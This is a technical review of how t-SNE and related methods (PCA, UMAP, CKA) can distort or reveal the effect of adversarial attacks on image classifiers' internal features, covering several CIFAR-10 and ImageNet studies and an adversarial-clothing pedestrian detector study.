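A point that is far from all the others in the data often doesn't stand out on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues measure how isolated a point is by the width of the empty gap between it and the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They call the highest value in a set of points its outlier number. They proved that the outlier number of any finished t-SNE map of a large dataset is at most about 3.27, no matter how extreme the outlier is in the data.

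The limit follows from the minimum share of $1/(2n)$ that every point has in the data. On the map, let $\gamma$ be the distance from the outlier to the closest other point and $\beta$ the diameter of the rest. The outlier's share of the map similarity is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2 + (n-2)\,\dfrac{1 + \gamma^2}{1 + \beta^2}}$$

When $1 + \gamma^2$ is more than about twice $1 + \beta^2$, this is less than $1/(2n)$. The outlier is then less similar to the rest on the map than in the data, and the springs tend to pull it back. The exact limit also depends on the directions of the forces. In practice, Bergam and colleagues rarely saw outlier numbers above 0.2, and sometimes the map placed an outlier among the other points.

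Their real-data example is a set of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They mapped a sample of 5,050, including 50 frauds, with 30 values for each transaction. The t-SNE map mixed the frauds in with ordinary transactions, while PCA, an older method, kept most of them apart. All 50 frauds counted as outliers, but only in the weak sense that some flat surface separates each one from the ordinary transactions. In 30 dimensions, many ordinary transactions would probably meet that condition too, so the PCA map is better evidence that the frauds stand out in the data.

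A fourth demonstration shows that adding central points can disrupt the clusters on a t-SNE map far more than adding remote ones. A language model had turned 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics into lists of 1,024 numbers, and the articles clustered by topic on the t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points, about 10% of the dataset, made by averaging articles across topics. This could halve the silhouette score of the original articles on the map. When they instead added 1,100 distant outliers, about half the number of articles, the topic clusters remained as clear as before.

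An attack may push an image's features into a region far from those of any clean image. A t-SNE map often hides this, because it tends to place such an isolated point beside the nearest cluster, where it looks like an ordinary member of the wrong class. A large group of attacked images with similar features could still form a separate cluster, since its members are each other's neighbours, but the map would not reliably show how far that cluster is from the clean data.

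### The case for t-SNE

Despite these limits, there are good theoretical reasons to expect t-SNE to show well-separated clusters if the data contain them. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that early exaggeration pulls the points of a cluster together exponentially fast until they lie within a small ball, provided that every pair within the cluster has a large enough $p_{ij}$. For datasets of up to roughly 20,000 points, the standard settings meet the theorem's requirements on step size and exaggeration. Their proof doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot, although they consider this extremely unlikely after a random start.

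*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) closed this gap for clusters that are roughly spherical and far enough apart. With high probability, two points from the same cluster are then at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside the cluster. For two Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while each cluster has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions, the centres would be 10 apart and the radii would be 100. t-SNE separates these clusters on the map even though two points from different clusters are only 0.25% farther apart in the original space than two from the same cluster.

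Arora and colleagues count this sensitivity as a success, while Bergam and colleagues call it exaggeration. Both are right. If a map separates two groups whose distances differ by a quarter of a percent, it correctly shows that there are two groups but exaggerates how distinct they are. Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem is also consistent with the impostors, because it defines a cluster by the $p_{ij}$, which an impostor shares with the original.

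Ignoring a constant offset can also help filter out noise. Suppose each of 2,000 coordinates contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise then adds about 10 to every squared distance, give or take about 0.4. Squared distances of 1 and 4 become roughly 11 and 14, and a method that relies on relative distances would treat the two neighbours as almost equally close. t-SNE still gives the nearer one a probability of about 0.8. Bergam and colleagues accept that the invariance may be useful for this reason. When they sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the number of dimensions rose, but the map looked much the same. The drawback is that t-SNE also ignores a constant offset that reflects a real lack of separation.

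The proofs cover only part of ordinary use. Arora and colleagues assume an exaggeration factor far above $k^2\sqrt{n}\,\log n$ for $k$ clusters and far below $n$. For 10,000 test images in ten classes, the lower limit is about 92,000 and the upper limit is 10,000, so no factor qualifies. Common software uses a factor of 12. Their result also describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, before the many normal steps.

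Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the conditions of both proofs on real datasets. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition failed for 23% of the pairs within clusters in a standard set of photographed objects and 48% in a set of handwritten digits. None of the datasets they checked met Arora and colleagues' separation condition. t-SNE often maps such data well anyway, so the conditions are stricter than necessary, but the theorems can't explain its success there.

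Yang, Chen and Corander also found five datasets with clear groups that t-SNE failed to show, including one with 58,000 measurements from a space shuttle. On the three smallest, trying perplexities from 10 to 150 didn't help. Better optimization didn't help either. A competing method produced layouts with clear clusters, but these layouts scored worse on t-SNE's objective than the unclear ones. A t-SNE map without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data have none, and the map with the lowest objective value is not necessarily the most faithful.

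Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found another problem with the objective. When more than three points are all equally far apart, the flat map that best satisfies the objective puts them all in one spot. For a large number of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with a fixed width for every bell curve, the best map puts nearly all of them in a tiny area. One explanation they consider for the good maps seen in practice is that gradient descent stops at a local minimum that looks better than the true optimum.

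### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the main alternative for a quick picture. It finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots each point's coordinates along the first two. Because this is a fixed linear projection, distances in the picture never exceed those in the data, and large differences along the plotted directions keep their true proportions. In the experiments of Bergam and colleagues, PCA roughly preserved how isolated an outlier was, and the point added at the mean appeared in the middle.

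A PCA picture shows only two directions, which are often too few. Arora and colleagues show ten Gaussian clusters that t-SNE separates but PCA merges into one cloud. An attack could also be invisible in a PCA picture if it shifts features mainly along a direction in which clean images vary little, even if the shift changes every predicted label.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is newer than t-SNE but also aims to preserve neighbours, so it is not an independent check. In preliminary experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP produced much the same map for the real cells and the impostor, and was just as unstable as t-SNE for nearly equidistant points. A single point at the mean disrupted UMAP's clusters less than t-SNE's, but several such points could still change UMAP's clusters considerably. UMAP also placed outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often left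 them at the edge.

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 researchers, lists visualizing clusters as the typical use of both t-SNE and UMAP. It defends such maps as a way to notice surprises, such as wrong labels or duplicated samples, and to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

### What a fair map of an attack requires

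A t-SNE map can only support a claim about an attack if it shows clean and attacked images together. t-SNE assigns positions to the points it is given but produces no formula for placing new ones. Rotating or reflecting a map also leaves the objective unchanged, so if a researcher maps the clean and attacked images in separate runs, the cat cluster may be at the top of one map and at the bottom of the other for reasons unrelated to the attack. In a joint run, all the points share one layout. Comparing that layout with a separate map of the clean images alone shows whether the attacked images have disturbed the arrangement of the clean ones.

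The map should also show which attacked image came from which clean one, for example by joining a sample of pairs with lines. Suppose an attack moves every cat into the dog cluster and every dog into the cat cluster. If the colours stand for predicted classes, the attacked images form two distinct clusters, just like the originals, and a reader cannot see that every prediction is wrong. Colouring by true class would reveal the swap, but only the lines show how far each image moved in the layout and whether images that started together ended up together.

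A pattern that appears with several random starts and several perplexities is less likely to be an accident of the optimization than one seen in a single run. Arora and colleagues suggest a perplexity close to the expected cluster size. For the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images per class, that would be 1,000, far above the usual range of 5 to 50. Very large values can merge everything into one clump, so it makes sense to try a wide range. Van der Maaten and Hinton thought that picking the best of several maps was much less of a problem than picking the model that does best on a test set, because the purpose of a map is to see structure in the data at hand. That is reasonable for exploration, but when a map serves as evidence that a defence works, readers also need to see the runs that support the claim less well. Repeating runs can't remove a distortion that all of them share, such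 as the invariance to added distance.

Any claim about distance therefore needs a check in the original feature space, and a robustness score computed from distances on the map would inherit the map's distortions. Three simple measurements cover most of what readers try to infer from such pictures. The share of an attacked image's nearest clean neighbours that belong to its true class shows whether it has really changed neighbourhoods. Its distance to the closest clean image, compared with the usual distance between clean images, shows whether it has landed in an empty region. And in the penultimate layer, the distance to the boundary between two classes $a$ and $b$ has an exact formula, because the last layer is linear:

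$$\frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot R(x) + c_a - c_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the list of features, and $w$ and $c$ are the last layer's weights and constant for each class. The value is positive where class $a$ has the higher score and negative where class $b$ does. If an attack changes the network's prediction from cat to dog, the value for that pair of classes changes sign, and its size shows whether the features are just across the boundary or far beyond it.

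## Two CIFAR-10 networks mapped layer by layer

Accuracy can't show whether two networks fail in the same way when attacks reduce both to almost 0%. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) looks for a difference between two undefended CIFAR-10 networks by mapping clean and attacked images at many layers to see where the attacked images separate from the clean ones.

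### The networks and the attacks

The first network, WRN-28-10, is a wide residual network designed by people. It has 28 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The second, DENSER, has ten convolutional layers and was designed by neuroevolution, an automated search that repeatedly mutates network designs and keeps the best ones. Valentim and colleagues used the published weights of both networks without retraining them.

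They randomly split the 10,000 test images into two balanced halves ten times and analysed one half of each split. Mean clean accuracy on these 5,000-image sets was 94.84% for WRN-28-10 and 93.68% for DENSER. They attacked only the correctly classified images, using three versions of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. One used cross-entropy, another the difference of logits ratio, and the third that ratio with nine target classes. Each ran for 100 steps without restarts, with perturbations of up to 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2). Every attack reduced both networks' accuracy to below 0.45%, though a few images were still classified correctly after some of the ℓ2 attacks.

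In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) found that DENSER kept 18.10% accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, while WRN-28-10 fell to 0.08%. They planned to look for an architectural cause. DENSER's last layer converts class scores into probabilities, which can round gradients to zero. When they removed this step for the 2024 attacks, DENSER's apparent resistance vanished. Masked gradients probably explain the earlier result, although the attack algorithm changed at the same time.

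### A score for overlap on the map

For each layer, they ran t-SNE on the features of the clean and attacked images, with a perplexity of 50 and 1,500 steps. They started the layout from a PCA projection instead of random positions, which removes one source of variation between runs.

They then reduced each map to one number. Let $c_i$ be the map position of clean image $i$, $a_i$ the position of its attacked copy, and $y_i$ its true class. The two overlap if

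$$\|c_i - a_i\| < \min_{j:\,y_j \ne y_i} \|c_i - c_j\|$$

In words, the attacked copy must be closer to its original than any clean image of another class is. The score is the share of pairs that overlap, from 0 to 1. Here is an invented map with two cats and two dogs:

| Image | Clean position | Distance to nearest clean image of the other class | Attacked position | Distance moved | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
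| Cat 1 | (0, 0) | 5 | (0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| Cat 2 | (2, 0) | 3 | (2, 4) | 4 | No |
| Dog 1 | (5, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | 4 | No |
| Dog 2 | (9, 0) | 7 | (3, 0) | 6 | Yes |

The score is 0.5, but it doesn't separate the harmless moves from the harmful ones. The copy of cat 2 fails the test even though the two clean cats are still its nearest clean images. The copy of dog 2 passes because dog 2 started so far from the cats that a move of 6 counts as small, even though the copy lands right next to a cat. The score therefore measures how far images move relative to their distance from the nearest other class, not where they end up.

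The test also gets easier to pass in later layers. Early in a network the classes are still mixed, so the nearest image of another class is usually close, and a pair overlaps only if the attacked copy has hardly moved. Near the output the clean classes form separate clusters, so a copy can move farther and still overlap. A score near zero in these later layers therefore means that attacked copies have moved far on the map.

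### Where the score drops

The early layers of both networks scored close to 1. WRN-28-10 has three groups of four residual blocks, in which each block adds its result to its own input, and the steepest drops came in the last group. These are the results for the cross-entropy attack:

| Network | Budget | Where the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | ℓ2 | Below 0.4 from the 23rd of 28 convolutions, almost zero after the second block of the last group |
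| WRN-28-10 | ℓ∞ | Almost zero after the first block of the last group |
| DENSER | ℓ2 | Starts to fall late, drops below 0.4 only at the last of ten convolutions |
| DENSER | ℓ∞ | Drops at the fourth convolution, returns to nearly 1, then falls to zero by the last convolution |

The other two attacks gave similar results, except that DENSER's score stayed high until later in the network.

Valentim and colleagues conclude that the differences emerge "early on, in the feature extraction layers". The scores do fall in those layers, before the layers that do the final classification, but only DENSER's temporary drop comes early. The other large falls come late in both networks.

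On the map of DENSER's last layer under the ℓ2 attack, clean images cluster by class. Attacked images also form clusters, but each cluster contains several true classes, and almost no attacked images overlap with their originals. At the last convolution, the attacked images that no longer overlap with their originals seem to surround the clean images. The last-layer map of WRN-28-10 is similar, but the attacked images are more scattered.

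### What the location of the drop can show

The score distinguishes two networks that accuracy under attack could not. Under the ℓ2 attack, clean and attacked images separate over the last six of WRN-28-10's 28 convolutions, but only at the last convolution in DENSER. Valentim and colleagues call the score a robustness metric, but a drop in the score may not mean that the layers before it are robust and the layers after it are the weak spot.

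When DENSER's score returns to nearly 1 under the ℓ∞ attack, the harmful change is still present in the features. The network's layers form a single chain, so the features at any one layer completely determine the final label, and the remaining layers misclassify practically every attacked image. The recovery therefore can't mean that the network repaired the damage. The attacked images look almost unchanged on the map because the change is small compared with the differences between images, but later layers amplify it. The score drops where the change becomes large, which may not be where a defence would help most.

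The recovery might also come partly from the map. The score compares distances on the map, and t-SNE does not preserve the distances between the original features. For example, an attack could shift every image's features in the same direction by the same amount, slightly more than the distance between close neighbours but much less than the distance between classes. t-SNE could then draw the clean and attacked images as separate groups, and the score could fall to zero even though every image stayed in its own class's region. Running the same test on the original features would show whether the map contributes to the recovery, but Valentim and colleagues don't report it. Their ten splits can't show this, because they all use the same 10,000 images and the same trained networks.

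The comparison between the two designs is weaker still. Valentim and colleagues report that more than 20% of WRN-28-10's convolutional layers have low ℓ2 scores, compared with 10% of DENSER's. But DENSER's 10% is a single layer, the smallest share above zero it could have. They also compared only one trained network of each design, and they report that attempts to retrain the models and reproduce the published WRN-28-10's results failed. They suggest that the training procedure may matter. If so, the difference between the two networks can't be credited to their architecture. They also didn't study an adversarially trained network, so there is no evidence that the score would be higher in a network that withstands attacks.

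They proposed that the score could guide neuroevolution towards designs that resist attacks. Their later search method, described in *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026), uses accuracy under FGSM for this purpose. They reasoned that a stronger attack would reduce every undefended candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving nothing to select on. The best design averaged 93.47% clean accuracy over ten ordinary training runs. Of the clean images it classified correctly, it still classified 47.88% correctly under FGSM but only 0.13% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

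### The same comparison without a map

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, had already compared clean and attacked features layer by layer, and they included adversarially trained networks. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works on the original features. Put the clean features of $n$ images in a table $X$, with one row per image and one column per feature, and the attacked features in a table $Y$. Shift every column so that its average is zero. The linear version of CKA is then

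$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number comes from a more intuitive calculation. For each table, list how alike every pair of images is, measured by the inner product of their rows, and then compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is 1 if the lists agree up to a constant factor and 0 if they are unrelated.

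CKA thus compares the relations between images and ignores their positions. For example, two cats and two dogs might have a single feature with clean values of −1, −1, 1 and 1. If an attack swaps the classes, giving 1, 1, −1 and −1, CKA is 1 because every pair is as alike as before, even though every image has moved to the other class's position. The overlap score would be 0. If the attack instead moves one cat and one dog, giving −1, 1, −1 and 1, CKA is 0 and the overlap score is 0.5. The uniform shift that could mislead t-SNE has no effect on CKA, because centring the columns removes it.

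Cianfarani and colleagues used WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the ImageNet subsets. In the undefended networks, clean and attacked features were very similar in the early layers, up to about a third of the way through the network on the ImageNet subsets. Their similarity, measured by CKA, then fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until the last ten or so layers, out of about 80 in WRN-28-10 when steps such as pooling are counted as layers. Clean and attacked features diverged more in wider robust networks.

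High CKA similarity does not guarantee correct labels. The adversarially trained WRN-28-10 had 87.6% accuracy on clean test images but only 44.2% under attack. The attack may change the features enough to cross a decision boundary but too little to disturb the overall pattern of relations that CKA measures.

The two methods agree on the main result for undefended networks, that attacked features stay close to clean ones in the early layers and have little in common with them at the end. This agreement strengthens the result because the methods have different weaknesses and Cianfarani and colleagues trained their own WRN-28-10. A near-zero CKA at the last layer also fits the mixed clusters on the t-SNE maps, since CKA would have stayed high if whole classes had swapped places. The methods agree less well on where the separation begins. CKA declines over much of the network, whereas the overlap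 score drops most steeply in the last group of blocks. This difference is plausible because the overlap score counts a pair as overlapping until its displacement passes a threshold. DENSER's temporary recovery remains unconfirmed because Cianfarani and colleagues didn't test that network.

### Weaknesses of CKA

A few extreme points can dominate CKA, because large feature values produce very large inner products. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took the features of 10,000 images from the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and moved those of one class away from the rest without crossing class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered features fell quickly towards zero, although one linear classifier could still label over 90% of both sets correctly. Moving the features of a single image far enough also lowered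 CKA drastically. An attack that moved the features of a few images very far could therefore make it look as if the whole layer's features had changed.

High CKA values can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained one, even though their filters looked very different. They also retrained a network to produce CKA charts of their choice, including pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, and the network's accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points from 85.9%.

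Another weakness appears when a layer has many more features than the sample has images. Even random features then make every pair of different images look about equally unrelated, so two unrelated layers produce similar lists. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA tends towards 1 in this case and proposes a correction. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the bias grows in proportion to the ratio of features to images.

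This bias could produce a pattern like the one Cianfarani and colleagues found, because the early layers of WRN-28-10 produce over 160,000 numbers per image and the penultimate layer only 640. They calculated CKA in batches of 1,024 images with a method they describe as unbiased, which should remove most of the bias. It can't remove all of it, because CKA has no unbiased estimator. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Centered Kernel Distance* and recommend a related distance that does have one.

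### Other layerwise measurements

Studies that use neither t-SNE nor CKA also find large changes late in CIFAR-size networks. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) measured how closely the direction of an image's features matched the average for its class at each layer of ResNet-20, a small residual network. Clean images moved steadily closer to the correct average, while attacked images departed from this pattern. A threshold on this similarity detected 80.28% of the attacked images.

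Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's output as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. In an 18-layer residual network, images attacked with PGD activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many patterns as clean images in the early and middle layers, and 2.8 times as many in the last group of layers. FGSM images activated about 1.3 times as many in the early layers but almost the same number as clean images in the last group. The change in the last layers therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

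*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, with tests of four undefended architectures on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It measured the average squared change per feature between a clean image and its altered copy at each stage of a network, then how much this change grew from one stage to the next. It used cropping, flipping and random noise to establish the normal range of growth for harmless changes. Growth exceeded that range at one or more stages for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest increase between stages made up 70% of an attacked image's total growth.

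The location of that jump varied. In all four CIFAR-10 networks it was most often the last step, from the penultimate features to the class scores. An overlap score that has already reached zero by then can't show this growth. On CIFAR-100 the largest jump usually came on entry to the last group of convolutional layers, as it did in the two residual networks on ImageNet. In the other two ImageNet networks, which use the older VGG design, it was most often the first step after the pixels. The late separation in WRN-28-10 and DENSER is therefore a poor guide to where attacks take effect in other networks.

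## Which classes attacked images move towards in feature space

By the last layers of an undefended network, the features of attacked images usually have little in common with those of the originals. They may move deep into another class, scatter among all the classes, or only just cross a boundary, depending on what the attack optimizes and how the network was trained.

### Features copied from an unrelated image

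Most attacks aim for a wrong label and accept whatever features produce it. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed for particular features instead. They took two unrelated photographs, a source $I_s$ and a guide $I_g$, and looked for a small change to the source that would give it the guide's features. If $\phi_k(I)$ is the list of features of image $I$ at layer $k$, the altered image is

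$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

This objective uses no labels. The budget δ was usually 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, slightly more than the 8 now common for CIFAR-10, and the guide was not visible in the altered images.

Their main network was CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier with 4,096 features in its penultimate layer. They matched these features for 100 random pairs of images. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. At this budget, the distance from the altered image's features to the guide's was, on average, 12% of the original distance between the source's features and the guide's.

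Sabour and colleagues also compared the nearest neighbours of the altered image and the guide, leaving out the guide itself, because a matching label doesn't prove that the altered image's features look like those of a natural image. The two images had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and shared at least two in 95%. In five other networks, all three neighbours matched in 72% to 91% of pairs. On a t-SNE map, an image altered this way would probably look like an ordinary member of the guide's class.

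The original attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which aims only for a label, has a different effect on the penultimate layer. Of the units active for either the source or the altered image, 39% were active for both under this label attack, compared with 12% under the feature attack. The label attack also produced less typical features, which a simple statistical model of the surrounding natural images described poorly. A wrong label therefore doesn't imply that an image has taken on the typical features of the wrong class.

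The near-linearity of networks does not easily explain the feature attack either. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet with its linear approximation around the source image, the attack never brought the features closer to the guide's than about 80% of the original distance. The attack also does not depend on what the network has learned. With one kind of random weights and the same limit on perturbation size, the average distance again fell to 12%. Engstrom and colleagues later found that adversarial training makes such matching much harder.

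These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and their results don't hold for every dataset. On low-resolution images and handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues often had to change the original so much that traces of the guide image became visible.

### Attacked trucks among the birds

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, used t-SNE to see where PGD attacks with no target class move images. They mapped the penultimate-layer features of several CIFAR-10 networks. In the undefended network, 1,000 attacked deer images split into well-separated groups by the wrong class the network assigned. A second map showed clean birds, clean trucks, and attacked trucks that the network labelled as birds. The attacked trucks lay in the middle of the clean birds. In an adversarially trained network, some attacked trucks stood apart, but most were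 still inside the bird cluster.

The second map includes only trucks that the network classified as birds, and the last layer is linear, so their features had to be on the bird side of the boundary. The map also suggests how deep among the birds they are, but this is less certain because t-SNE tends to pull isolated points towards the nearest cluster.

Mao and colleagues responded by adding a triplet loss to adversarial training. It compares three images: an attacked image $x'_a$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same true class, and a clean image $x_n$ of another class. With $h$ for the penultimate features, the loss is

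$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\big(0,\; D(h(x'_a), h(x_p)) - D(h(x'_a), h(x_n)) + m\big), \qquad D(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance $D$ depends on the angle between two lists of features, and $m$ is a margin. Suppose an attacked truck is at distance 0.5 from a clean truck and 0.2 from a bird, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is 0.4, and training reduces it by moving the attacked truck towards the clean one and away from the bird. The loss reaches zero once the attacked truck is at least 0.1 farther from the bird than from the clean truck. The full objective also includes the usual cross-entropy loss on the attacked image and a penalty on large feature values.

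A randomly chosen image of another class is usually far away already, so it contributes nothing to the loss. Mao and colleagues therefore used the nearest such image in a batch of training images. This choice accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps and 20 restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 87.14 | 45.21 |
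| Adversarial, with matched class scores for clean and attacked images | 89.79 | 45.98 |
| Triplet loss, random image of another class | 81.02 | 45.55 |
| Triplet loss, nearest image of another class | 86.21 | 50.03 |

The gain over plain adversarial training was 4.8 points, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the gain under the same kind of attack was only 1.2 points.

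Mao and colleagues' map of the new network shows the misclassified trucks at the edge of the bird cluster, but measurements in the original feature space suggest a smaller change than the map does. They divided the average distance between misclassified attacked images and clean images of the wrong class by the average distance among those clean images. At 8/255, the ratio was 1.05 with adversarial training and 1.09 with the triplet loss, so in both networks the attacked images were almost as close to the wrong class's clean images as those images were to each other.

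A vote among the 50 nearest neighbours gave the true class for 47.5% of attacked images after adversarial training and 51.7% with the triplet loss. These figures are close to the accuracies under attack, so the neighbourhoods add little beyond that here.

The triplet loss is also outdated as a defence, since RobustBench now lists far more robust CIFAR-10 networks and the 50.03% predates AutoAttack. Later work still shapes the feature space. For example, *Robust Proxy* (Lee and Ro, 2023) generates representative features for each class from images altered to be hard to attack, and trains the network to pull images of that class towards them.

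### Mixed classes and the choice of norm

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, report what looks like a different outcome, in which an attack mixes all the classes. They used PCA, not t-SNE, to reduce the 512 penultimate features of ResNet-18 networks to two dimensions, and coloured the CIFAR-10 images by class. In the ordinary network, clean images clustered by class, but a 20-step PGD attack mixed the classes heavily under either norm, especially ℓ∞.

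They then tested each adversarially trained network with the norm it had not seen in training. Some classes, such as automobiles and trucks, stayed clustered, although the clusters were closer together than without an attack. The accuracies show a similar contrast between ordinary and adversarial training:

| ResNet-18 training | Clean (%) | Under ℓ2 PGD (%) | Under ℓ∞ PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
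| Ordinary | 95 | 27 | 7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 91 | 64 | 61 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 94 | 55 | 57 |

Garaev and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ attacks disturb features more than ℓ2 attacks do. They support this with measurements on larger networks, ResNet-50s, using a correlation measure that equals 1 when clean and attacked features are the same up to a linear transformation. For the ordinary network, the value was 0.69 under an ℓ2 PGD attack with a budget of 0.25 and 0.59 under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.025. For the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the corresponding values were 0.99 and 0.82.

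But these budgets are far from equal. The ℓ∞ attack can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.025, which gives an ℓ2 length of 1.39, more than five times the ℓ2 budget. This larger budget alone may explain why the ℓ∞ attack disturbs the features more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

The accuracies also need caution, because an undefended network that keeps 27% accuracy was probably tested with a weak attack or one with a small budget. Garaev and colleagues also estimated how far images lie from the nearest decision boundary. The estimated distance was smaller for the ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks (0.10) than for the ordinary one (0.18), even though the network trained against attacks was far more accurate under attack, so they question whether the estimate is reliable.

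The mixed classes are compatible with the orderly groups Mao and colleagues found, because Garaev and colleagues coloured the points by true class, while Mao and colleagues coloured the attacked deer by the class the network predicted. A map of mixed classes therefore shows that the features' structure no longer matches the true labels, not that the structure is lost. A PCA picture can also make classes overlap when they are separate in the 510 dimensions it leaves out.

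Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoid this problem by measuring which wrong classes are nearest in pixel space, without a flat projection. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. For each image, they looked for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to that, and so on for 50 directions. They recorded the wrong class found in each direction and computed the entropy of these classes, which is 0 if they are all the same and rises as they become more varied.

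Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, including deer (1.41 to 1.98) and cats (1.56 to 1.97). It fell for birds (1.72 to 1.59) and ships (1.74 to 1.39). Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the nearest wrong classes more varied and less closely tied to resemblance. But part of the increase may come from larger changes, since the changes in the robust network became visible at around the 20th of the 50 directions.

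Cars had the lowest entropy in both networks, at 1.01 with ordinary training and 1.26 with adversarial training, so an attacker who takes the shortest route from a car reaches relatively few classes. This is consistent with the maps of Garaev and colleagues, where cars stay clustered, but ten images per class are too few to establish a link.

### How a small shift changes the answer

An attack can also change the label while the features hardly move. Suppose a network has 512 penultimate features, its score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by 2, and the difference between the two classes' weights, $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$, has length 1. If the features move a distance $t$ straight towards the dog side, the gap between the scores shrinks by

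$$t\,\|w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}\| = t$$

A move slightly longer than 2 therefore changes the network's answer. If the features of two cat images are typically 10 apart, the attacked image is still much closer to its original than to any other image. t-SNE would probably draw the two points very close together, although the network now answers "dog". A move of the same length in a random direction would typically change the gap by only $2/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.09. The direction matters far more than the distance, and a t-SNE map doesn't show whether a move points towards a decision boundary.

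*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that PGD changes each input feature roughly in proportion to how closely it aligns with the difference between the two classes' weights. This fits Gorton and Lewis's suspicion that features interfere with each other, since even features unrelated to either class can overlap with this difference.

How far an attacked image's features move past the decision boundary depends partly on when the attack stops. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change tends to leave the image just past the boundary. PGD with a fixed budget keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which may explain why Mao and colleagues' attacked truck images appeared deep among the bird images.

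*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) recovers an attacked image's original label by using the image's closeness to the decision boundary. Once a separate detector has flagged an image, Morimoto, Morita and Ono attack it again until the network's prediction changes, then take the new prediction as the correct label. They expected this to be harder for attacks that stop farther from the boundary or aim for an improbable class, but they report consistent results for those too.

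### A pedestrian detector that misses people

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of a pedestrian detector, shows both large and small movements on one map. It tested clothing printed with a pattern that makes detectors fail to detect the wearer. The pattern is plainly visible, so the usual perturbation budgets don't apply. The detector, YOLO-v5, draws boxes around people and gives each box a confidence score. The study counted a person as detected only if this score was above 0.5.

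The study collected 525 photographs of people wearing the pattern and 525 without it. It took the features just before the detector's final layer, reduced them with PCA, and mapped all 1,050 photographs together with t-SNE. The photographs clustered by scene. Overall, the attacked images were shifted away from the clean ones, though the two sets partly overlapped.

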